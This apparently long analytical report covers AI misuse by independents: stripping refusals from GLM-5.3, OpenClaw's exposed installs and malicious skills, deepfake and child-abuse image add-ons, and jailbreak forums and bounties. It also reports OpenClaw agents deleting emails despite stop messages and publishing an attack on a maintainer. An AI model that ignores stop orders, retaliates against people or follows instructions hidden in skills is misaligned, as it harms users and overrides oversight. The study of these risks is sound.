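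GLM-5.3's working browser exploits suggest that open-weight models soon caught up on some of this, but Anthropic's test and the Kimi K3 test may have differed in difficulty, so their results can't be compared to show how much. Barry gives a more direct update in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reporting that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber ability.

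| Measurement | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so Barry's figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. It also doesn't support a forecast that the gap will keep shrinking. Danger can grow even if the gap stays the same, because the open-weight models six months from now should be about as capable as today's closed ones.

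The gap also understates how much publication changes for an outsider. CAISI and AISI switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability. The public can't do that, so for someone whom the closed services refuse, an open-weight model that trails by six months may be the best hacking assistant available. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) already treated the argument over restricting Mythos Preview as no longer relevant. That was a little early, since GLM-5.2 matched models older than Mythos Preview in AISI's tests that summer.

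### Whether removing refusals adds skill

Removing refusals from GLM-5.3 changes little because the original model had few to remove. Irregular encountered none, and the lowest success rate in Anthropic's tests was 64 percent. If repeated tries were independent, an attacker with that success rate would get through within three tries about 95 percent of the time, so an uncensored version mostly reduces the number of tries needed.

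In long tasks, however, a model that never refuses can look more skilled than it is. An attack may take dozens of steps, and a single refusal can end it, so the model may finish more often without knowing anything new. Removing refusals can also make a model less reliable, because the same weights serve many purposes and changing them can disturb other behaviour. The roughly 3 percent of faulty answers from Sokhansanj's modified models may be a sign of this.

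An AI agent that failed on 3 percent of its steps, whether by refusing or by producing nonsense, would get through 50 steps without a failure only about 22 percent of the time. Someone who removed every refusal but introduced errors at the same rate would gain nothing. This example shows only how a small loss of quality could matter, because real agents often recover from a bad step and Sokhansanj tested single answers from other models. Measuring how much quality GLM-5.3 lost would require running the same hacking tests on the official version and a modified one, and Irregular tested only the official version.

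Modification may widen access more in biology than in hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, but it evidently blocked some. CAISI also found that it may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. A person who runs the model privately can bypass both protections by changing the weights.

Someone could also add capability by training a published model to hack better, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. This requires practice environments, a way to check whether each attack worked, and enough chips to train a model with 700 billion weights. Le Fil IA describes the circulating versions only as unrestricted, which implies that they refuse fewer requests.

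### Who can run a model this large

The official model page on Hugging Face gives instructions for running GLM-5.3 locally, but very few people have suitable hardware at home. Its 700 billion weights take up about 700 gigabytes at one byte each, or 350 gigabytes at half a byte each, which is still many times the memory of a gaming graphics card. GLM-5.3 Flash is easier to run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion weights, which would take up about 160 gigabytes at half a byte each.

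*GLM 5.2*, by okuvshynov, describes a programmer who found even GLM-5.2 "way too slow" to run at home and paid for a hosted copy instead. About 41 percent of the modified models that 10a Labs counted have between 3 and 8 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 is roughly 90 to 230 times larger than those. Most of the uncensored models that people can run on a laptop are therefore a poor guide to the risk from GLM-5.3, and vice versa.

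An individual could afford to rent the hardware. Saxe estimates in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 runs on eight H200 chips, with about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total. At the $2 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for training, eight chips would cost $16 an hour, or about $2,700 a week. H200s may cost more, but an ordinary criminal could still pay for a short job. Saxe considers it trivial to fine-tune GLM-5.2 to accept any request and expects a black market in hosted copies, so most attackers wouldn't need to run the model themselves.

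Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has argued that weights alone don't reproduce what a model can do in practice. According to a summary on 4o4-ai, he thinks critics of open-weight models overlook the computing and software that a user also needs. His argument is a fair reply to the claim that anyone with a laptop now has a tool like Mythos Preview. It is less convincing about organised criminals, because each attempt AISI's testers made at a whole network with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46.

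The need for large computers gives some institutions a chance to intervene. Cloud companies have account and payment records for people who rent chips, though they may not see what the chips are doing. People who own their chips don't need to go through a cloud company.

### Whether serious attacks followed

In early October 2026, Lambert used GLM-5.3 in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* to challenge the alarm about open-weight models. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert thought that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with an acceleration in attacks but no sudden change in kind.

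Lambert was answering strong predictions. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos Preview in criminal or hostile hands would be "an actual disaster", and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Anthropic had warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

A month is a short time to judge this. Attackers first have to set up the model, find a target and get in. The victim then has to notice, and investigators have to work out which model, if any, the attackers used. They may never find out, because the developer has no records of how a private copy of GLM-5.3 is used, and the attack code may not show which model wrote it.

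A month with no public cases proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose criminals used GLM-5.3 in 20 serious break-ins, each had a 50 percent chance of becoming known within the month, and investigators could identify the model in a tenth of those they knew about. The expected number of public cases would be one, and there would be about a 36 percent chance of none.

These delays can't explain why the most alarming predictions haven't come true, though. If attackers had brought down power grids or payment systems across a country, people would have noticed at once, even if no one could name the model. The quiet first month is therefore decent evidence against sudden, widespread disaster, but only weak evidence against a rise in ordinary break-ins. This fits well with Lambert's distinction between an acceleration and a sudden change.

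There were also reasons to expect a slow start. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that many of the AI-made exploits researchers had seen in real use were still poor, although attackers could now build their own tools from GLM-5.2 instead of buying stolen access or jailbreaks from other criminals. One expert said that attackers were less skilled at using the models than their ambitions required.

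Lambert became less sure after late October, when so many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed, including ones in the programming language PHP and the coding platform GitLab, that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it and not being a security expert. Lambert also conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works.

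Vulnerability disclosures aren't attacks, and many of the people who look for vulnerabilities want to fix them. Lambert took reports of strain on emergency responders as a sign of "the system working". Lambert also pointed to an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Getting victims to visit the site is a real obstacle, but criminals routinely overcome it with phishing messages.

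Actual losses also followed. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a breach of a US Air Force cloud system, and breaches at the password manager 1Password and several AI companies, all within a few weeks. The list doesn't link any of them to GLM-5.3. It also includes accidents, such as a router upgrade that halted American flights. Cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed, so the Binance theft alone is poor evidence of a change, as Lambert noted.

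## Models and agent software that independents built themselves

The people who removed GLM-5.3's refusals started from a model that Z.ai had trained. Other independents have built more themselves. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, trained language models from scratch in 2021 and 2022. In late 2025 a single developer began OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on a person's computer and accounts. These are probably the best examples of independents doing more than removing safeguards from laboratories' models, although EleutherAI needed companies' computers and OpenClaw needs other people's models.

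### EleutherAI's language models

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on the chat service Discord. They wanted a public equivalent of GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own service. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most early members were software engineers, machine learning hobbyists or researchers from other fields. After a year, EleutherAI still called the work "our little hobby project".

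Companies supplied the computers. Leahy had free use of Google's AI chips through a research programme, and the group trained its first models on them. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to lend graphics chips for a larger model. In return it asked only for public thanks, a smaller version that would be cheaper to run, and publication of the weights. Leahy told VentureBeat that a smart group could build such models if it had "access to unreasonable amounts of computer hardware".

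The volunteers did more of the work on the training data themselves. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's training text, so they assembled their own collection, the Pile, with more than 825 gigabytes of scientific papers, legal documents, computer code, subtitles and other text from 22 sources. At least one company also used it to train a model, Jurassic-1. The design of the volunteers' largest model mostly followed GPT-3's. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) explains that testing many training settings wasn't practical, so the volunteers estimated some of them from the ones OpenAI had published.

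GPT-J, which EleutherAI released in June 2021, had 6 billion weights and performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022 with 20 billion weights, and was then the largest language model of its type that anyone could download. Black and colleagues compared it with a 13-billion-weight model from Meta on 32 tests. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 and worse on 4, and on the other 6 the difference was too small to tell which was better. But it remained well behind the best private models. The full GPT-3, by then almost two years old, was nearly nine times larger, and companies had trained models with more than 500 billion weights.

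Training GPT-NeoX-20B took roughly 5 × 10^22 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token. The run would have cost a little over $200,000 at the speed the group got from its 96 chips and the $2 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for newer chips. Kaplan gives 10^26 operations, about 2,000 times as many, as the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Money was only part of the reason volunteers fell behind. EleutherAI's history of its second year describes a chip shortage, members with day jobs, and a long lull after GPT-NeoX-20B, when several leaders left for paid work. The group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year while asking them to work for free. Leahy founded a company, partly because it is hard to get people to do boring work without pay. Gao and Ben Wang, who had worked on GPT-J, joined OpenAI.

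EleutherAI also had less reason to continue. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth in size among public models, and the largest matched the full GPT-3. The group became a non-profit institute in early 2023. According to its website, it now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who mostly study models and build research tools and safeguards.

Some of the most original work around EleutherAI involved images. In July 2021 OpenAI released several image generators. By EleutherAI's account, OpenAI was willing to release them only because the generators could draw nothing outside a fixed list of categories. Six days later, an EleutherAI member who went by RiversHaveWings had connected them to CLIP, another OpenAI model, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. The combination could draw from a written description, which neither part could do alone. The pictures were worse than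 those of DALL-E, OpenAI's purpose-built system, but the method needed at least tens of thousands fewer chip-hours of training. OpenAI had apparently missed this capability because it judged the generators on their own.

Black and colleagues defended releasing GPT-NeoX-20B by arguing that companies and governments able to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than "a random individual". That is plausible for one individual, but the relevant harm is the total from everyone who might misuse a published model. Google and CoreWeave could have stopped the project by withholding their chips, but only before the group published the weights.

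### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

A language model produces only text. To act, it needs agent software, also called a harness or scaffold. This software gives the model a list of tools, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results to it, and repeats. A basic version is a short loop, so agent software is much easier for a hobbyist to build than a language model is.

AutoGPT made agent software famous. Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, published it at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user gave it a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to plan steps, search the web and save files. It received more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within about a month, but it seldom finished anything substantial. It tended to repeat steps, drift from the goal and run up the user's bill.

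Agents became useful in large part because models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, cites one harness that solved 49.0 percent of a set of programming problems with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2 percent with the later Claude Opus 4.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had previously built a software company, wrote the first code for OpenClaw on 25 November 2025 as a weekend project. The program was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. Steinberger did not train a model for it. It runs on the user's machine and uses either a hosted model or a local one. The user sends it instructions through messaging apps, and it remembers preferences and projects between conversations. Users can also install "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code for particular jobs, according to AI Engineer's profile of the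 project.

OpenClaw gained 600 contributors and 196,000 GitHub stars in less than three months (Willison, 2026). A start-up was already advertising a version for non-technical users around the Super Bowl, although Willison suspected it had no product yet. In July 2026, the OpenClaw project claimed that people were creating 4.5 million new agents every week, but this promotional figure doesn't show how many people use the agents.

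### Security failures and malicious add-ons

OpenClaw can read email, run commands and hold passwords, which makes it useful but also means that anyone who takes control of it can do a lot of damage. In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found a flaw that let a malicious website steal a user's login token and take full control, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. On 31 January, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 21,639 installations that their owners had left reachable from the public internet (SecurityWeek, 2026). These installations were exposed to attackers, but not necessarily broken into.

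Criminals also used ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12 percent. It later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). By 5 February another security team, Antiy CERT, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings. The skills then installed programs that stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Publishing a skill required only a single file and an account more than a week old.

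The number of malicious skills is uncertain. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports 335 on a marketplace of more than 5,700 skills. Automated scanners don't settle the number, because they rarely agree. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 submissions in which more than 80 percent of the suspect skills were flagged by only one of three scanners, and 0.69 percent by all three. Either each scanner misses many malicious skills or they raise many false alarms, and a user who relies on one scanner can't tell which.

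All of these figures count packages, not victims. More direct evidence of infected computers comes from early 2026, when attackers tampered with Axios, a common software component. A security firm found that malicious code had run on affected machines, and the attack reached OpenClaw installations. But many other programs use Axios, so OpenClaw was only one of the ways the malicious code got onto computers.

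Some agents caused trouble without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted many emails and ignored messages telling it to stop. Yue said the software had lost the instruction to wait for approval when it shortened a long conversation to save space. The same month Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, which then published a post attacking him. These harms were small, and two well-publicised cases are little evidence of how often such things happen.

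### How much of an agent's ability comes from the software

Published comparisons of agent software appear to disagree. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three widely used harnesses. On 45 difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 depending on the harness, and a small Qwen model solved 10 to 15. Unlike most earlier studies, the study also repeated runs with nothing changed. Switching harnesses changed the outcome on about 13 percent of tasks, about the same share as rerunning the same harness.

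*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects on 63 hard command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed under four harnesses.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
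| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Claude Opus 5 completed almost twice as many tasks in OpenHands as in PI, while GPT-6 Astra did better in PI. The 27-point gap is probably too large to be luck, though Li and colleagues scored only one run of each task. One cause was that PI sets no default time limit on commands. A model could wait forever on a command that hung, though GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits.

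Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give a way to divide the credit:

variance of scores = variance between models + variance between harnesses + variance from how well each pair fits

Applied to the table, this attributes about 88 percent of the variation to the model, 2 percent to the harness and 10 percent to the fit, which also includes luck. For the two highest-scoring models alone, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the model's share drops to about 42 percent. That is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' argument that software often matters more than the choice of model, but only for long tasks and among leading models of similar ability. Good software can affect which of two strong models does better, but none of these harnesses brought DeepSeek V4 Pro above 10 percent.

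*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, found that changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. A developer that safety-tests a model with only one scaffold may therefore underestimate what outsiders will get it to do.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for OpenClaw itself. It tested 12 models on office and household errands across 35 simulated services such as Gmail and Slack. Each model worked in a simple loop and in four harnesses that people actually use, including OpenClaw. On average, models scored 0.05 percentage points lower in those four harnesses than in the simple loop. With Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenClaw improved results on errands that the agent could finish alone but worsened them on those where it had to ask the user for missing information.

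Companies' own software sometimes did better. In *ClawsBench* (2026), four models without extra guidance succeeded 2 to 29 percentage points more often in their makers' harnesses than in OpenClaw. With guidance, the gap shrank to at most 6 points.

All of these tests supplied a harness and connected the tools in advance, so they can't measure how much a model gains from having agent software at all. That gain is large, because a model without agent software can't send an email. But little of it is specific to OpenClaw, since a simple loop would have done about as well. OpenClaw mainly widened access, because people who would never have written a loop or connected it to their accounts could now have a working agent.

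### Careless deployment and quick adoption by institutions

Most of the documented danger from OpenClaw therefore came from careless deployment on a large scale. Exposed installations, stolen login tokens and a marketplace with almost no checks are familiar security failures. An agent makes them worse because it may treat the text of a skill as instructions and already has the access to follow them. Steinberger's project could have required more from publishers at the start, and users could have given their agents fewer permissions. Companies that host models could have cut off abusive agents, except those running on local models.

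The OpenClaw project has since brought in VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to help check skills. In a post on its security record, the project accepts that no software that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default, but argues that being open helped it improve faster. Outsiders did help, but much of their help came after people had connected their accounts.

Institutions adopted the idea very quickly, partly because some of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were selling coding agents before OpenClaw existed. OpenAI hired Steinberger on 15 February 2026, 82 days after OpenClaw's first code (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote on his website, steipete.me, that OpenClaw could have become a huge company but that he had already spent 13 years building one. He wanted to make an agent that even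 his mother could use, and he thought this would require access to the newest models and research.

By July 2026 OpenClaw belonged to a non-profit foundation with its first full-time staff. OpenAI was a major donor, Nvidia had packaged the software with its own models, and Microsoft had built a workplace product on it. Steinberger still makes the project's technical decisions while leading a team at OpenAI. He no longer has a hobbyist's resources, and in October he claimed to have used $10 million worth of tokens in a month (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*).

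## Image models adapted for sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

Careless use of OpenClaw put strangers' passwords and email at risk, but few of the victims are known. The harm from image models is much better documented. Individuals have adapted these models to make sexual pictures of real women and of children. Such pictures are a kind of deepfake, a realistic AI-made image or video of a real person.

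A company or university trains a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, and publishes its weights. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, grew out of university research. Black Forest Labs released a stronger model, Flux, in August 2024. Users then publish add-ons, small files that change what the model draws without changing its weights. Many add-ons only teach the model an artistic style. Others make it depict a particular person or a particular kind of sexual content. Training an add-on takes a home computer and little time, and people who download it don't need to know how it was made.

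Removing a chatbot's refusals mostly widens access, but making one of these add-ons also adds a little capability. The original model may not have learned what a little-known actress looks like, and it can't draw her reliably without further training. Nearly everything else that makes the picture convincing comes from the original model.

### The Oxford count of deepfake models

The most detailed count comes from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which collected the public records of every model tagged "celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. It counted 34,439 such models by the end of 2024, 80 percent of them add-ons. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

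They also labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, using the names and descriptions on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 percent of those depicted women. Civitai hosted nearly all of them, and Hugging Face had 197.

Famous people were the most popular targets. Of the 100 most downloaded "celebrity" models on Civitai, 46 depicted people who work in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult films and 13 internet personalities. But those 100 models accounted for only about 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total. The rest were spread over more than 34,000 other models, some of which depicted people who were hardly famous, including a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

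Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a "celebrity" model, half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Civitai let users tip the makers, but the tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500, or about 4 cents per model. Tips can't have been much of an incentive, though some makers may have taken private commissions.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Among the models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 29 percent of the Flux versions depicted real people, compared with 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion versions. The timing is consistent with hobbyists doing more once a company releases a better model to adapt, though it doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump.

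The study doesn't show how many of these models people used for pornography. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they relied on what uploaders wrote. About 14.5 percent of the "celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and well under 1 percent carried a more explicit one. Those figures probably understate how many were intended for sexual images, because Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be vague. But a model of an actress isn't necessarily a pornography tool, so it would be wrong to count all 34,439 as such.

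Downloads also don't show how many images people made, since one download could lead to thousands or none. The researchers couldn't see models that people kept to themselves or shared privately, and they relied on uploaders to tag their work correctly. The figures describe Civitai before it banned models of real people in 2025, under pressure from payment companies.

### Tools that target politicians

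Hugging Face looked like a minor host in the Oxford study, partly because the researchers included only models that had the name of one of the two model families in the title and at least ten downloads a month. Investigations in 2025 by 404 Media and Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, found hundreds of tools on the site for making deepfake pornography of female celebrities.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described an account with more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. The targets included sitting members of Congress from both parties, a prominent woman in the White House and one of the country's most senior judges. Many were women on the American right. The intent is much clearer than for most of the models in the Oxford study, because the filenames showed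 that the add-ons were designed for a model used mainly for pornography.

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent and had removed some of the tools that reporters found in 2025, but most of the accounts behind them apparently still existed a year later. Transformer didn't report how often the political add-ons had been downloaded, or whether pictures made with them had circulated. A single anonymous account offered add-ons for more than a dozen powerful people, which shows how little it takes to target them.

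According to ThreatCluster's *Hugging Face Hosts AI Models Enabling Non-Consensual Deepfakes*, the research group AI Forensics examined a set of requests to such tools and found that 83 percent sought to undress someone, usually a woman. Nearly 7 percent targeted minors. This suggests that sexual use does occur, though one set of requests can't represent everyone who uses image models on the site.

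### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, is one of the few hotlines allowed to search for such material as well as act on public reports. The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

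That is an increase of more than 26,000 percent, mainly because the starting number was so small. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total rose by only 14 percent, which implies that the number of still images fell by about a third. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity then found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

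| Period | AI-made still images | AI-made videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 (implied by the 14 percent rise) | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 (4,512 in the later release) | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not in the release |

The number of still images in the first half of 2026 therefore exceeded the total for 2025 but not the implied total for 2024. At the same rate, the full-year total would be about 12,600, a clear record.

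These figures depend on where analysts look as well as on how much material exists. The charity also counts an image as AI-made only if its source or the file's metadata indicates that it is, so it probably misses some of the most realistic ones. It can't see what people keep on their own computers or share through encrypted services. But the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some people make large sets of images of the same child, so the count is a poor guide to the number of offenders or victims. AI-made material was still a relatively small proportion of everything reported to the charity in 2025.

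Sixty-five percent of the AI-made videos fell into the most serious category under British law, compared with 43 percent of the other criminal videos the charity assessed in 2025. Girls appeared in 97 percent of the AI-made images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models offenders' "tool of choice" because they run privately and nobody moderates them. Offenders also share add-ons. In December 2025 analysts examined one forum that offered 202 models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims and child celebrities. In an earlier case, one offender shared models of 128 victims. Much of this work is unpaid, at least openly, and skilled makers receive praise and a reputation. Elsewhere on the web, people advertise the resulting material for sale.

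The charity's description of the tools comes from its analysts' observations, and it doesn't say what share of the images came from open models. The analysts also learn a lot from forums whose members care deeply about anonymity, and so would prefer to run a model at home. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is unlikely to discuss it on those forums. The evidence about committed offenders is therefore good, but it is much weaker for everyone else.

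Add-ons may also become less important. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that some newer models can produce a convincing likeness of a child without one. Better models probably explain much of the jump in videos between 2024 and 2025, since video models improved enormously in that period and offenders are unlikely to have become hundreds of times more skilled. The people who adapt these models benefited from improvements they didn't have to make themselves.

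### Nudify services and mainstream chatbots

Many people make sexual deepfakes without an add-on, using a "nudify" service, which is a website or app that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, from ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, identified 31 websites that offered tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. Together they received 20.7 million visits in May 2025.

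That is more visits in one month than the "celebrity" models on Civitai had downloads in just over two years. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, since a visitor may leave without making anything and a single download may produce images for years. Some of the 31 sites also offer tools to download, so the list isn't limited to commercial services. Even so, these figures make it hard to conclude that hobbyists' add-ons are the main way the public gets access to this technology.

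Nudify services are a particular problem in schools. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 reported that someone had used such an app on their pictures. The authorities identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. In a British survey, about one in eight 13- to 17-year-olds said they had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others.

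It is hard to say how much of the nudify business belongs to independents, as with the small firms that sell uncensored chatbots. Many nudify services probably run on open-weight models, perhaps with modifications that hobbyists made for free. If so, hobbyists contributed to these services, but the owners turned that work into something a 14-year-old can use in a minute.

With mainstream chatbots, the same company supplies both the capability and the access. The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to a study reported by the Guardian in January 2026 and cited by the Internet Watch Foundation. "Sexualised" is a broad term, and many of the images may have been legal. None of this required an independent developer to train an add-on, remove a safeguard or publish a model.

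Grok's three million images in 11 days come to about 270,000 a day. The "celebrity" models on Civitai averaged roughly 19,000 downloads a day over the period that Hawkins and colleagues studied, so each download would have had to produce about 14 images to match Grok's rate. That is quite possible, and the models were available for far longer. The comparison shows that one company's decisions about a popular product can matter as much, over a short period, as the work of thousands of hobbyists, though it doesn't show that Grok did more harm in total.

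Grok seems to have been less important for committed child abusers. In January 2026 the charity's analysts saw an offender share 16 images, three of which were criminal under British law. The offender said the images came from Grok, but the analysts couldn't verify this. Forum users mostly advised against using Grok or similar services for this purpose, because a company can keep records and identify its users. Some forums banned people who tried.

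How much independents contribute therefore depends on the user. If every add-on had disappeared in 2025, a boy who wanted a fake nude of a classmate could still have used a nudify app. An offender afraid of leaving records would have lost more, because online services were a poor substitute. He might have trained an add-on himself or waited for a model that didn't need one, but either would have taken more effort or time. Nobody has measured how much the add-ons helped either kind of user.

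### Why the harm requires so little skill

The harm is widespread mainly because the output is harmful in itself. Someone who gets hacking advice from a chatbot still has to break into a computer, and someone who gets biological advice still has to succeed in a wet lab. A person who makes a sexual deepfake has no comparable step left, since sending it to a classmate or posting it online takes a few seconds. Making child abuse imagery can be a crime even before anyone else sees it.

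This also makes reliability much less important. A faulty step can ruin a long cyberattack, whereas someone making pictures can easily throw away the bad ones and try again. The picture doesn't have to fool an expert to cause harm, either. One girl whose classmates made fake nudes of her when she was 14 said she felt the same shame and guilt as she would have over a real photograph.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has also received reports from girls whose blackmailers had used AI to make them appear naked. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. A study by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol,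 cited by the IWF, estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. It isn't clear from that number which tools people used, so it can't be divided between hobbyists and companies.

The argument some people make, that a wholly synthetic image has no victim and might even give offenders a harmless substitute, clearly fails when the image depicts a real child or when someone trained the model on photographs of abuse. The charity has followed one survivor, whom it calls Olivia, for years. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have circulated free add-ons trained on pictures of the abuse she suffered as a small child.

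The argument is harder to settle when an image depicts nobody and comes from a model trained on no abuse material. The IWF says there is no evidence that such images reduce offending, and warns that they may encourage it. It cites a survey of 5,171 people who used abuse material, in which 44 percent said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with children and 37 percent said they had sought it. The survey covered abuse material in general and had no comparison group, so it can't show that viewing caused the contact, let alone that synthetic images would. A more straightforward objection is that investigators who can't tell synthetic images from photographs may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist instead of helping a real one. Britain has made it a crime to adapt a model to produce such material, as well as to make the material itself.

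## Who finds jailbreaks, and the Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

Hobbyists who adapt image models work on downloaded weights. Closed models can't be downloaded, so anyone who wants forbidden help from one has to find a jailbreak or copy someone else's. Uncensored models give that help without a jailbreak. In 2022 and 2023, amateurs found hundreds of jailbreaks. The most consequential recent discoveries have come from government testers and companies. Amazon's researchers made the discovery that led to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 going offline in June 2026.

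### Forums, challenges and bounties

People began trading jailbreaks on Reddit, Discord and dedicated websites soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *“Do Anything Now”*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks that appeared between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 28 accounts that kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts worked about 95 percent of the time on the models then behind ChatGPT. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, calls those early systems trivial to jailbreak. One famous prompt was universal, so the same text worked for requests about hacking, weapons or sex.

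Developers responded with better refusal training and with classifiers, and began inviting people to attack their models. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, describes a two-month exercise that Anthropic ran on an early set of classifiers. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But those classifiers also blocked many harmless questions, so Anthropic built a more lenient version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. By its own count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four passed all eight levels, at least one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of participants' time, which is much less than security experts charge.

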